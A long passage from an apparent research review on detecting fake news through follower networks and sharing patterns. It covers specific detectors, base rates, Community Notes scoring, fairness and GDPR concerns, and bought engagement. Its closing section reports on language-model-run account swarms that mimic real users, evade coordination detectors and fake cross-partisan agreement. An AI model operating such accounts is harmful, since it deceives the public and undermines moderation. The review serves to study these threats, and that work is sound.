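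Kim and colleagues built DAWN, a detector that gives more weight to early reposts, meaning those within 30 minutes of publication for PolitiFact stories and within five minutes for GossipCop stories. They found that early reposters tended more strongly than later ones to share only true or only false stories. They attributed this to confirmation bias, since people with strong opinions react quickly. DAWN links two articles if the same people reposted both, counts the early and late reposts behind each link, and learns to weaken links that probably join a true story to a false one. Its F1 score was 89.8 on PolitiFact and 93.0 on GossipCop, compared with 84.7 and 85.7 for the best competing method.

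The pattern among early reposters may be partly due to small samples. Someone who shares true and false stories equally often has a 50% chance of looking completely one-sided in two reposts, but less than a 1% chance in eight. Dividing each person's reposts into early and late leaves fewer in each group, so the smaller group will look more one-sided. Reposting a celebrity story within five minutes could also be the work of an automated feed rather than a result of confirmation bias. DAWN's gains suggest that the timing is informative whatever the cause, but the method only uses people with several reposts, so it doesn't help with new accounts.

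### Sharers with no history

Splitting the data by user is harder than splitting it by date or event. If someone shared one story in the training set and another in the test set, a researcher has to delete that person from one of the sets, and doing this for everyone would leave some stories with hardly any sharers. In *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by splitting the data by date, then sorting the test posts by how many of the people involved had appeared in the training data. They call people who had not appeared there "cold users".

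The main dataset, Fakeddit, contains 583,305 Reddit posts that have text and at least one comment. About 27% of its 1.6 million users are cold. The researchers built a network of the rest, linking two people if one commented on the other's post or replied to the other's comment. They turned each person's position in this network into a list of 128 numbers using node2vec, a random-walk method similar to DeepWalk. A graph neural network received these lists together with the text of the posts and comments. In the basic version, every cold user got the average of all the known users' lists.

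The table shows the accuracy of three kinds of graph network on Fakeddit. The column for always answering "true" is calculated from the number of true posts in each group.

| Users who appeared in training | Test posts | Always "true" | Text only | Text and user lists | With stand-ins for cold users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31,327 | 74% | 83–86% | 93% | 93% |
| Some, up to half | 63,915 | 79% | 78–83% | 89–90% | 88–89% |
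| None | 21,397 | 59% | 66–69% | 63–69% | 72–76% |

The user lists added 7 to 10 points to the text model's accuracy when the sharers were familiar. When no sharers were familiar, the lists helped none of the three networks and lowered accuracy for two. The fall in accuracy from 93% to between 63% and 69% overstates the effect of unfamiliar users, because the text model also did worse on those posts. Between the first row and the last, the GCN's accuracy fell by 30 points with user lists and by 17 with text alone, so more than half of the drop comes from the posts being harder to judge.

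Karnam and colleagues give each cold user a stand-in. For a commenter, their method finds the training posts whose text is most similar to the current post, then picks the comments on them that are most like the new comment and the replies before it. The stand-in is the average of the lists for the people who wrote those comments. One version, which used 19 similar posts and 72 similar comments, added 7 to 9 points when all the users were cold and did 5 to 7 points better than text alone.

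The stand-ins depend entirely on text. The same person gets a different stand-in for each comment, so the method estimates what kind of person usually writes such a comment rather than what this particular person is like. That can be useful, but it makes the detector depend on wording, unlike one that uses only the network.

User histories also look more useful on Fakeddit than they might be elsewhere. Its labels come from the theme of each subreddit (a Reddit forum), so knowing which forums a person visits reveals much about the label.

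On GossipCop, only 16 of the 1,094 test stories had no familiar users, too few to study. Among the rest, 61% of the stories with mostly familiar sharers were true, while 82% of those with at most half familiar sharers were false. A rule that calls a story false when at most half of its sharers appeared in training would, alone, be right 66% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing. The likely cause is again the loyal audience of E! Online. A detector that learned this rule would wrongly flag a true story that reached new people.

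### What a newcomer's follow links can add

Karnam and colleagues link people through their comments, so a person with no history of activity has no links. But someone can follow accounts for months, and so have follow links, without posting anything.

In the example of communities A and B, a sharer from A multiplies the odds that a story is false by 7/3, or 2.33. Suppose Leo has never shared a story before, and that 80% of the accounts that members of A follow are in A, compared with 20% of those that members of B follow. Leo follows one account, which is in A. The chance that a sharer's one followee is in A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for a false story and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for a true one, so Leo's post multiplies the odds by 0.62/0.38, or 1.63. With two followees, both in A, the factor is 2.09. With three, all in A, it is 2.27, almost as high as if we knew for certain that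 Leo was in A.

But a new account may follow nobody, and then the factor is 1. People also often start by following celebrities or large news outlets. If both communities follow these equally, we learn nothing about Leo from his following them. So a new account often lacks both kinds of evidence. This may matter more for false stories, because the people who spread them in Vosoughi and colleagues' data tended to have newer accounts and follow fewer people.

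Nobody seems to have separately measured how well follow links work for cold users. The calculation suggests that follow links most help people who have been on a platform for a while and follow plenty of accounts but rarely share news.

### Ageing over 180 and 260 days

Monti and colleagues tested how quickly their model goes out of date. For whole stories, they trained and validated on the earlier 80% of web addresses and tested on the later 20%, using a series of overlapping time windows. Performance declined slightly, and only once the average dates of the training and test stories were more than 180 days apart. For single cascades, performance fell by only 4% after 260 days. They suggest this is because single cascades are smaller and simpler, so the model has to learn cruder features that last longer.

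The windows are too small to support precise conclusions. A window for whole stories held 73 web addresses on average. If 17% of them were false, as in the full dataset, a window had about 12 false stories, which gives an AUC near 0.9 a standard error of about 0.06. Chance could therefore hide a real decline of five points, or produce an apparent decline of a few points when nothing had changed. The windows for single cascades held 314 cascades on average, but many of those carried the same stories, so they provide less independent evidence than 314 unrelated cascades would.

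Even so, a model that loses a few points in nine months holds up far better than the models that lost half their accuracy on Twitter15. One likely reason is that Monti and colleagues had 1,129 web addresses for 1,084 claims, so there were few repeated events to exploit. The model for single cascades also ignored the words of the tweets. But neither test excluded accounts the model had already seen, so the tests don't show how it would do with new users.

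### From politics to celebrity gossip

A change of topic hurt performance more. In *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection*, a text-free model trained on PolitiFact stories did poorly on GossipCop, and vice versa. The researchers attribute this to differences in the number of nodes and links in the two sets of graphs. Training the model further on the second dataset made it do well there but poorly on the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

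They tried two remedies from continual learning, a field that studies how to train a model on one task after another. Gradient Episodic Memory keeps a few hundred old examples and doesn't allow the model's error on them to rise while it learns the new data. Elastic Weight Consolidation keeps no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the old task:

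loss = loss on the new data + (λ/2) × Σ F × (θ − θ_old)²

Here θ is a weight, θ_old is its value after the first task, F measures how much that weight mattered and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 100, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if F is 1, but only 0.005 if F is 0.01. The model can therefore change unimportant weights with almost no penalty.

When the model was trained on PolitiFact and then GossipCop, a weak penalty (λ = 1) gave accuracies of 66.5% on PolitiFact and 78.4% on GossipCop. The strongest penalty tested gave more balanced accuracies of 73.7% and 75.0%, but these were 7 to 9 points below the 81.1% and 84.4% scored by models trained on each dataset alone. Gradient Episodic Memory generally did better than Elastic Weight Consolidation, and both took only slightly longer than ordinary training.

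Both remedies need labelled stories on the new topic, so they don't help on its first day. The two datasets also come from the same platform, so the experiment tests a change of topic but gives little evidence about a change of platform. There seems to be no published test of a follower-based detector on a second platform, or on data several years newer than its training set.

### Waiting for people to share

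Even a detector that handles new topics and new users has no network signal until people share the story. To measure the delay, Monti and colleagues cut off each story's spread after a given number of hours and trained a separate model for each cut-off. For whole stories, the AUC passed 90% after about two hours and stopped improving after about 15, when 86% of the tweets in the study's 24-hour window had appeared. For single cascades, it levelled off after about seven hours, when 91% of the tweets had appeared.

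The two-hour result may be too optimistic. Monti and colleagues describe cutting off the cascades but don't mention cutting back the counts of replies, likes and retweets, which the model also received. If they kept the final counts, the two-hour model had information from after the first two hours. Fact-checkers had also chosen to check these stories, which averaged about 390 tweets each, so most of them probably had many sharers within two hours, while an ordinary false story might not.

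Most individual cascades never become large enough to classify. Monti and colleagues required at least six tweets, which fewer than 4% of cascades reached, and Rosenfeld and colleagues required 600 accounts. Combining a story's cascades gives a detector more data, but this requires waiting until enough people have posted the link separately.

The continual-learning study used only a story's first 100 tweets, or those from the first five hours if there were fewer. Without any text or follow links, it reached F1 scores of 0.81 on PolitiFact and 0.83 on GossipCop. According to the paper, Twitter's request limits might prevent outsiders from getting follower data in time. At the old limit of one request a minute, one login would have needed about 100 minutes to download the followee lists of the first 100 sharers. Twitter itself wouldn't have had this delay.

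*Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors using a story's early spread had little or no advantage over detectors using only the article's content. With the first 10% of the interactions, the best spread-based model was 86.3% accurate on PolitiFact and 86.9% on GossipCop, while the best content-only models scored 88.0% and 87.8%. With the first 30%, the spread-based models were less than a percentage point ahead. A live system also can't tell when it has seen the first 10%, because nobody knows how large a story's spread will be until it is over.

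### Simulating the sharers

Gu and colleagues' own solution, AVOID, simulates a story's spread instead of waiting for people to share it. A text classifier first judges each story, and the system simulates sharing only when the classifier has low confidence. Agents run by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, act as the sharers.

To create the agents, the researchers grouped real comments from the training data by topic and viewpoint, and had a language model write a persona for each group. Most agents are "diffusers", which can comment on a story, forward it, like it or only view it. They have a short-term memory of what their friends recently did and a long-term memory of older events. A few "verifiers", modelled on influential users, can also check the story with fact-checking tools and issue warnings. The agents are placed in a network taken from a real platform. The story starts with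 randomly chosen agents and spreads along the links for a fixed number of steps. A graph attention network then processes the resulting graph, and the system combines its output with the article's text.

AVOID was 96.0% accurate on PolitiFact, 88.2% on GossipCop and 93.6% on Weibo. The best of 14 other methods scored 92.6%, 86.4% and 91.8%. On PolitiFact, the lead is about five articles out of 148. Simulating the spread of every story, including the easy ones, raised accuracy by another 0.6 to 1.2 points, but the language model processed more than three times as much text.

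The simulation can't show how real people reacted to a new story, because nobody has reacted yet. It relies only on the article, the personas, what the language model learned in training and the results of the fact-checking tools. Using the article and personas amounts to reading the text again and predicting how typical commenters would respond. This may help a weak text classifier, but it isn't independent evidence like the behavior of real sharers. The personas also seem to be assigned to network positions without regard to the real users in those positions. If so, agents who follow each other are no more alike than strangers, and the simulation lacks the homophily that makes real follower networks informative.

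The language model's own knowledge and the tools can add real evidence, but some of it may date from after the story was published. The PolitiFact and GossipCop stories are mostly from 2018 or earlier, and DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, so the model may have seen the fact-checks during training. The tools might also find an existing verdict. Neither could happen with a story published this morning. *It's about Time* (2023) raises the same concern about training for BERT, which is newer than the rumour benchmarks used to test it. Gu and colleagues split the stories into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 7:1:2 and don't mention ordering them by date, so their test doesn't rule out the overlaps described earlier either.

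Removing either the personas or the verifiers from AVOID lowered its accuracy. But the tests did not include shuffling the links among the agents, or asking the same language model, with the same tools, for a direct verdict. Shuffling the links matters because Karn and Jensen found that rewiring them at random hardly changed accuracy on GossipCop. Asking for a direct verdict would show whether the simulated crowd adds anything to what the model can do alone. The closest available comparison is with GenFEND, in which a language model writes comments as various readers but no story spreads between them. AVOID beat it by 6 points on PolitiFact and by about 3 on the other two datasets, though GenFEND has no fact-checking agents, which could account for the difference.

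As evidence that the simulation is realistic, Gu and colleagues compared simulated cascades with real ones. On PolitiFact, the average depth was 4.5 in the simulation and 4.2 in reality, the structural virality was 2.9 and 2.8, and 58% of simulated comments were positive against 55% of real ones. These figures combine true and false stories, so they don't show whether the simulation reproduces the real differences in how the two spread. It would need to do so to help a detector.

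## When the network marks a community, not a falsehood

A network-only detector learns which parts of the follower network shared false stories in the past and judges each new story by who shares it. It will therefore flag a true story that is popular mainly in a community with a bad record. It will also pass a false story that spreads in a community with a good record, or one that spreads everywhere, as some of the controversies that UNES misjudged probably did.

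### A story that belongs to one community

In the earlier example, community A contained 70% of the people who share false stories and 30% of those who share true ones, so each sharer from A multiplied the odds by 7/3. That calculation treats every true story as equally interesting to A. Suppose instead that each story appeals mainly to one community, which supplies 90% of its sharers, and that three quarters of false stories and one quarter of true stories appeal mainly to A. On average, A still supplies 70% of the sharers of false stories (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7) and 30% of the sharers of true ones.

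Now 20 people share a new story, 18 of them from A. If the story was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, multiplying their factors gives odds of about 770,000 to 1 that it is false. The correct odds are 3 to 1, because the 20 sharers show only that the story is one of A's, and such stories are three times as common among false stories as among true ones.

A detector that flagged all of A's stories would catch 75% of the false stories and wrongly flag 25% of the true ones. Its AUC would be 0.75, the same as the best version of UNES. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a detector could reach that score by learning only which community a story belongs to. A better test would calculate the AUC separately for stories with similar audiences. In this example, it would be 0.5 within each community. Su and colleagues did not report such a breakdown. Their HealthStory results come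 closest, because most users there shared both true and false stories, and the network helped very little.

### Political differences in sharing

The communities most likely to cause this problem in American data are political, and some detectors use politics deliberately. *Beyond News Contents* (2017) argues that outlets with a strong left or right bias distort facts more often than mainstream ones, so an outlet's bias helps predict whether an article is false. *The Role of User Profile for Fake News Detection* (2019) found that people who mostly shared real news tended to be politically neutral, and suggests using political leaning as a cue.

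The best-known evidence of a political difference comes from Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They picked 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election. Half had used a hashtag supporting Donald Trump, and half had used one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

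To find out whether the two groups had behaved differently, the researchers collected ratings of 60 news sites from eight professional fact-checkers. They also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people, with equal numbers from each side, because critics often say fact-checkers lean left. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites by either set of ratings. The difference remained when only Republicans rated the sites, and it also appeared in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

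This is strong evidence that the two groups shared different sites, but it doesn't fully explain the suspensions. Accounts in the Trump group were also more likely to look automated, which is another reason to suspend them. The sample consists of politically active people in one election, and David Rand, one of the researchers, warned against applying the result to conservatives in general.

Site ratings don't establish whether a particular post was misleading. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) instead used Community Notes, the system in which X's users write corrections to posts and rate each other's. X shows a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that met this condition between January 2023 and June 2024, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many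 as on posts by Democrats. Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of English-language tweets, so the gap wasn't due to Republicans posting more.

The size of the gap depends on how researchers decide who is a Republican. Renault and colleagues inferred each person's party from the accounts they followed, using two published methods, and settled disagreements with a language model that read the person's tweets. One method alone gave a ratio of 1.7 and the other gave 2.1. The people who write notes also choose which posts to correct, so the ratio describes only the posts that attracted attention.

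### What a real difference is worth

If one community does share more false stories, a detector that uses this fact is using evidence. Balanced raters make the difference hard to dismiss as one side's opinion. They can still be wrong, because balance cancels mistakes that favour one side but not mistakes that both sides make, such as giving a low rating to a reliable outlet that few people have heard of.

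The weakness of the evidence is a bigger problem than its source. Suppose that 1% of posts are misleading and that Republicans and Democrats post equally often. A ratio of 2.3 then means that 1.4% of Republican posts and 0.6% of Democratic posts are misleading. The difference between the groups is large, but 98.6% of Republican posts are not misleading, so someone who knew only the author's party would learn almost nothing useful about a single post.

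### Audiences that disagree

One remedy is to look at how mixed the audience is rather than which side it is on. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, tested this on the browsing records of 6,890 Americans who had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). They measured a site's diversity by the variance of its visitors' positions:

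variance = average of (visitor's position − average position)²

Four visitors at 1, 2, 6 and 7 have an average of 4 and a variance of 6.5. Four visitors at 6, 6, 7 and 7 have a variance of 0.25. Four independents, all at 4, have a variance of 0, so a site visited only by independents counts as having no diversity.

Sites with more diverse audiences had higher NewsGuard scores. The correlation was 0.38 after the researchers allowed for each audience's average position, while the number of visitors had a correlation of only 0.03 with reliability. Diversity accounts for about 14% of the remaining variation, so it is useful evidence, but not enough to judge a site on its own. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with 13 more NewsGuard points for sites with mostly Republican visitors, but only 3 more for sites with mostly Democratic ones.

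Bhadani and colleagues then added diversity to a standard recommendation algorithm, which suggests sites that similar users visit. The suggested sites became more trustworthy, with the largest gains for people who had been visiting the least trustworthy ones, and the algorithm's predictions of what people would visit became only slightly less accurate. The researchers also ran a check that the follower-based detectors lack. They compared the rates at which the new ranking pushed trustworthy left-leaning and right-leaning sites off the list, and found no consistent difference.

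The method scores sites, and applying it to stories would be risky. A site builds its audience over months, but a false story can get a mixed audience in an afternoon if one side shares it in earnest and the other shares it to mock it. Counting a diverse audience in a story's favour would help avoid flagging true stories that circulate within one community, but it would also make false stories like this one look more credible.

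### Agreement across camps

Community Notes avoids part of this problem because its raters give an opinion on a note, whereas a sharer may mean anything by sharing. Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's algorithm then finds the numbers that best reproduce these ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant, i_u is how generous rater u is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint, and X's basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

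Suppose μ is 0.5, every i_u is 0, and the raters form two camps at +1 and −1. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the numbers that fit are i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. If both camps rate it 1, they are i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, and X publishes the note. These answers don't depend on the size of the camps. If 90% of the raters came from the first camp, the one-sided note would have 90% approval and still fail. (The real algorithm also pulls the numbers towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings.)

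Until February 2022, X published notes by majority, so 90% approval would have been enough. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after that rule changed. Contributors became less neatly divided into two opposing groups, even though the proportion of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The division also weakened among people who were active in both periods. It is less clear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators gave 80 later notes a higher average score than 80 earlier ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

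Requiring agreement leaves most notes unpublished. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a displayed note cut later reposts by 46.1% but a post's total reposts by only 11.6%. Together, these figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Other studies disagree about the effect. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement.

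Notes are even rarer in a crisis. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the proportion of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024.

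The rule is weakest on the falsehoods that divide people most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes using data on political positions in 13 countries, and they state their conclusion in the title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. A false claim that one camp sincerely believes may never get a note that both camps rate helpful, however clear the evidence is. But the rule also blocks partisan sniping. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in the period that Renault and colleagues studied, and 13 passed.

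People can also disagree about more than left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note two positions instead of one. The first corresponded to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Including it improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen.

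They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, since their estimated helpfulness was low in both versions of the model. Still, a detector that measured the mix of an audience by party alone would also miss divisions that don't follow party lines. It would count Republicans and Democrats who all distrust health agencies as a diverse audience for a false story about vaccines.

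### Ten thousand stories

Even a detector with equal error rates for every community would wrongly flag many stories, because most stories are true. Suppose 1% of 10,000 stories are false. A detector that catches 90% of false stories and wrongly flags 10% of true ones would flag 90 false stories and 990 true ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

False stories are much more common in the benchmarks. This is how the same detector would do on 10,000 stories with the proportions in three of them:

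| Proportion of false stories | False stories flagged | True stories flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed for a live feed) | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 17% (Monti and colleagues) | 1,530 | 830 | 65% |
| 23% (GossipCop, as used for SAFER) | 2,070 | 770 | 73% |
| 43% (the FANG articles) | 3,870 | 570 | 87% |

The 1% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the platform and on what counts as a story. On Bluesky, 0.08% of posts linked to low-credibility sites. If false stories were that rare, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

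UNES would do worse than the detector in the table. Its best version seems to have caught 14 of 20 false articles and wrongly flagged 5 of 28 true ones. At those rates, if 1% of stories were false, about 4% of its flags would be right. For 90% of its flags to be right, a detector that caught 90% of false stories could wrongly flag only about one true story in a thousand. To show that a detector is that accurate, researchers would need to test it on roughly 3,000 true stories with no false alarms.

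Low base rates also limit how much of a gap in flagging rates a real difference between communities can explain. In the two groups with 1.4% and 0.6% misleading posts, a detector with 90% recall and 10% false alarms would flag 11.1% and 10.5% of posts. If it flagged one group several times as often as the other, nearly all of the gap would have to come from unequal false alarms. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues argue convincingly that a neutral policy can lead to unequal penalties, but their argument applies to policies that mostly catch real violations.

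### Guilt by association

A follower-based detector can mark someone down for what other people did, as happened to account C in the averaging example near the start. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, score people in a similar way, by averaging how often the politicians and other public figures they follow make false statements.

Such scores are informative about people on average. Among about 3,000 users, the correlation between this score and the quality of the sites they shared was about −0.72 using fact-checkers' ratings and −0.54 using those of politically balanced groups. But following a dishonest politician for work counts the same toward a journalist's score as it does toward a devoted supporter's. The score is a reasonable description of what people are likely to see, but using it to penalise them is unfair to anyone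 whose own record is clean.

Follow links can reveal what a profile leaves out, which is how Renault and colleagues worked out people's political party. *Your most telling friends* (2021) used only the links between French members of parliament and their Twitter followers, and found that the main differences among the followers matched left and right, and then attitudes to European integration. Chandra and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that their detector, SAFER, eases ethical concerns because it doesn't use details such as location, race or gender, and so can't learn to associate population groups with particular behaviour.

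Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, some research, and data that people have manifestly made public themselves. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection extends to data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that implies a person's sexual orientation. A follower list can reveal someone's politics in the same indirect way.

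Following a politician from a public account may or may not count as manifestly making one's politics public. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court said that people who click "like" or "share" manifestly publish that information only if they have knowingly chosen settings that open it to everyone. The operator of a detector that never names a party could argue that its lists of numbers reveal nothing political, and no court seems to have ruled on that. But the argument gets weaker the more the detector's success depends on politics. Measuring the political mix of an audience raises the same difficulty, because someone first has to estimate each person's politics.

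### Uses the error rates can bear

The most defensible use of this method is to choose which stories people should check first. In the example, reviewers who checked all 1,080 flagged stories would find 90 false ones, compared with about 11 if they checked 1,080 stories picked at random. A false alarm would only take up their time.

The choice of what to review can still be unfair. If reviewers saw only community A's stories, they would never catch B's falsehoods, and the record of confirmed cases would make A look even worse when the detector was next trained. Reviewers can reduce this problem by also checking random stories from every community, which would let them estimate the false-alarm rate in each.

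Automatic removal is not defensible at these rates, because the platform would delete 11 true stories for every false one. Holding a story back from recommendations until someone checks it would do less harm, but 990 true stories would still lose some of their first hours, when most sharing happens.

Account penalties are worse, because errors add up over time. Suppose a platform penalised anyone with two flagged stories in 90 days, as Facebook did with Pages in 2020, but without using fact-checkers. Someone who shared 20 stories in that time, all of them true, would have a 61% chance of a penalty if each story had a 10% chance of a false alarm. In practice, the false alarms would fall repeatedly on people whose community has a bad record, including those who had shared nothing false. A platform that counted only stories a reviewer had confirmed as false would avoid most of these mistakes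 and would not need to consider whom the person follows.

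## Fake accounts, algorithmic feeds and closed follower data

A reviewer who acts on a network-based flag depends on the same three assumptions as most of the experiments: real people chose the follow links, news reaches people through those links, and whoever runs the detector can collect them. These assumptions were closer to true of Twitter in 2018 than they are of most platforms in 2026.

### The price of a crowd

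Monti and colleagues argued that detectors based on how news spreads would be very hard to tamper with, because individual users generally can't control the spread. Rosenfeld and colleagues argued similarly that one person can reword a post or open a new account, but changing the shape of a cascade takes concerted action by many users. Both arguments are right about people acting alone, but anyone can pay to have many accounts share a post together.

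NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, began testing the market for fake social media engagement in 2019. It bought 5,100 followers and about 49,000 comments, likes and views from 16 sellers for €300. Four weeks later, about four in five of these were still online.

For the latest test, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought engagement on 126 non-political posts they had created on seven platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered the engagement, which included 37,814 likes and 16,025 shares. The shares matter most here because detectors judge a story by its sharers. The researchers bought roughly 40 times as many shares as the average story in Monti and colleagues' data had tweets (about 390). They put the cost at €252, but they give the same total for a separate test of advertisements, so one of the two figures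 may be a mistake.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Bought engagement still visible after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(The two TikTok figures come from the researchers' table and their text, which disagree.)

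Platforms removed half of the fake accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. But on VKontakte and Bluesky, much or all of the engagement remained after the platforms removed the accounts that supplied it, so a detector that counted every recorded share would still count those accounts. Sellers delivered about three quarters of the orders within 72 hours, while removal took several weeks, which is too late for a detector that has to judge a story within hours.

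The experiment tested the platforms' defences, not a fake news detector. Hired accounts may not imitate a real audience convincingly. Most of what they promoted was cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political material, though Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues have seen the political part grow each year. An account that shares whatever its customers pay for has an odd sharing history, so a detector might learn to ignore the account. The purchases do show that getting thousands of accounts to act together is cheap, which weakens the argument that such coordination is too difficult to be a concern.

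### How detectors cope with manipulation

Graph detectors lose accuracy when someone manipulates the accounts that engage with a story. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025) describes graph neural networks for fake news as still "highly vulnerable" to this. The researchers simulated groups of malicious accounts and found that they could effectively challenge existing detectors. They then added the manipulated data to the detectors' training to make them more robust. This retraining prepares a detector for the kinds of manipulation it has seen, but new kinds may still work. However, an experiment on stored data leaves out the platform's own defences, such as X's removal of most of the fake accounts in the NATO test.

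Manipulation can also make a true story look false. If a detector has learned that certain accounts usually share false stories, it will rate anything they share as less credible, so someone could discredit a true report by getting those accounts to share it.

A fake account can follow anyone it likes, within the platform's limits, but it can't decide whom real people follow. A detector that relies on the choices of long-established users is therefore harder to manipulate than one that counts every follower and every share equally. SAFER, the detector that combined sharing histories with article text, depended heavily on a few very active accounts, and its advantage disappeared when Chandra and colleagues removed them. If a detector gets most of its information from a few accounts, its accuracy depends on who controls them.

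### Finding accounts that act together

Researchers first tried to identify bots one at a time. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), they began looking for groups of accounts when campaigns started to mix automated accounts with human ones. A general method from Pacheco and colleagues links two accounts if their behaviour is more similar than chance would explain, for example if they share the same links or post at nearly the same time.

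Suppose two accounts have each shared 10 of the 1,000 stories in a dataset. If they chose independently and at random, the chance of having five or more stories in common would be about eight in a billion. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so we would expect fewer than one such pair. If 200 turn up, the accounts probably aren't choosing independently.

Real people don't choose what to share independently of each other. Follower-based detectors work because people who follow each other share many of the same stories, but in a test for coordination the same similarity is grounds for suspicion. The regular readers of E! Online, who shared hundreds of its articles, would look like a coordinated network even if each of them acted alone. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) therefore separate four questions in *Beyond Disinformation*: whether the content is careless with evidence,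 whether the actors are authentic, whether they coordinate, and whether they hide any of this. A conspiracy theorist posting under their own name fails only on content. Thousands of people reacting to the same divisive event may look coordinated without anyone organising them. Malkamäki and colleagues advise gathering several kinds of evidence before concluding that someone planned the activity.

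If there is strong evidence that a group of accounts is coordinated, a detector can count the group as one sharer. In the example of communities A and B, each independent sharer from A multiplies the odds that a story is false by 2.33. Fifty accounts run by one operator reflect a single decision to share, so together they should multiply the odds by at most 2.33.

The best results for finding fake accounts include those of *ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025), which detects "troll" accounts that work for influence campaigns and converse like ordinary users. It builds graphs from replies, reposts and mentions, leaving out follow links, and trains GraphSAGE on features such as each account's number of links and neighbours. The average F1 was 96.4% on a Russian campaign on Reddit and 97.9% on five state campaigns on X. The Reddit score was 3.7 points higher than that of an earlier method,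 which used counts of interactions.

The Reddit figure is more trustworthy because a public archive covered regular users as well as trolls. X's files contain only the trolls' tweets, so a regular user appears only if a troll replied to, mentioned or retweeted them. If Saeed and colleagues built the graph from those files alone, regular users had links in only one direction, and the direction of an account's links would nearly reveal whether it was a troll. In a robustness test, they added artificial links among regular users and the model still found the trolls, which is somewhat reassuring.

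They also divided accounts at random, so trolls from the same campaign were in both the training and test sets. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling inflates the scores of bot detectors. It recommends testing on later events and other platforms, and comparing bots with real people who post just as often. Every troll in the data also belonged to a campaign that a platform had already caught, so the results may not apply to campaigns that escaped detection. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), studies of whole campaigns are often retrospective and hard to carry out in real time. This limits their use for fake news detection, which has to work while the story is spreading.

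### Accounts run by language models

Language models have made it easier to run many accounts that don't resemble one another. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words and adapt to people's reactions. Tests for coordination rely on suspicious similarity, so this variety would make the agents harder to find.

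According to *TeleTwin*, researchers have already documented botnets that use language models, and in an experiment called BotSim, detectors trained on older data were less accurate on a simulated botnet of this kind. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) also reports notable performance losses among leading bot detectors. Cyabra, a company that analysed accounts for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, found that newer accounts joined ongoing conversations with AI-generated text and images, whereas older ones mostly posted spam.

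An AI-run account could fool a detector that uses only follower networks by gaining real followers and a believable place in a community, and Schroeder and colleagues expect that such accounts can do this. Better writing alone wouldn't help, because the detector ignores text. Schroeder and colleagues also expect these accounts to create a false appearance of agreement across political camps. That would undermine the case for trusting stories with mixed audiences, because some of the apparent variety would come from a single operator.

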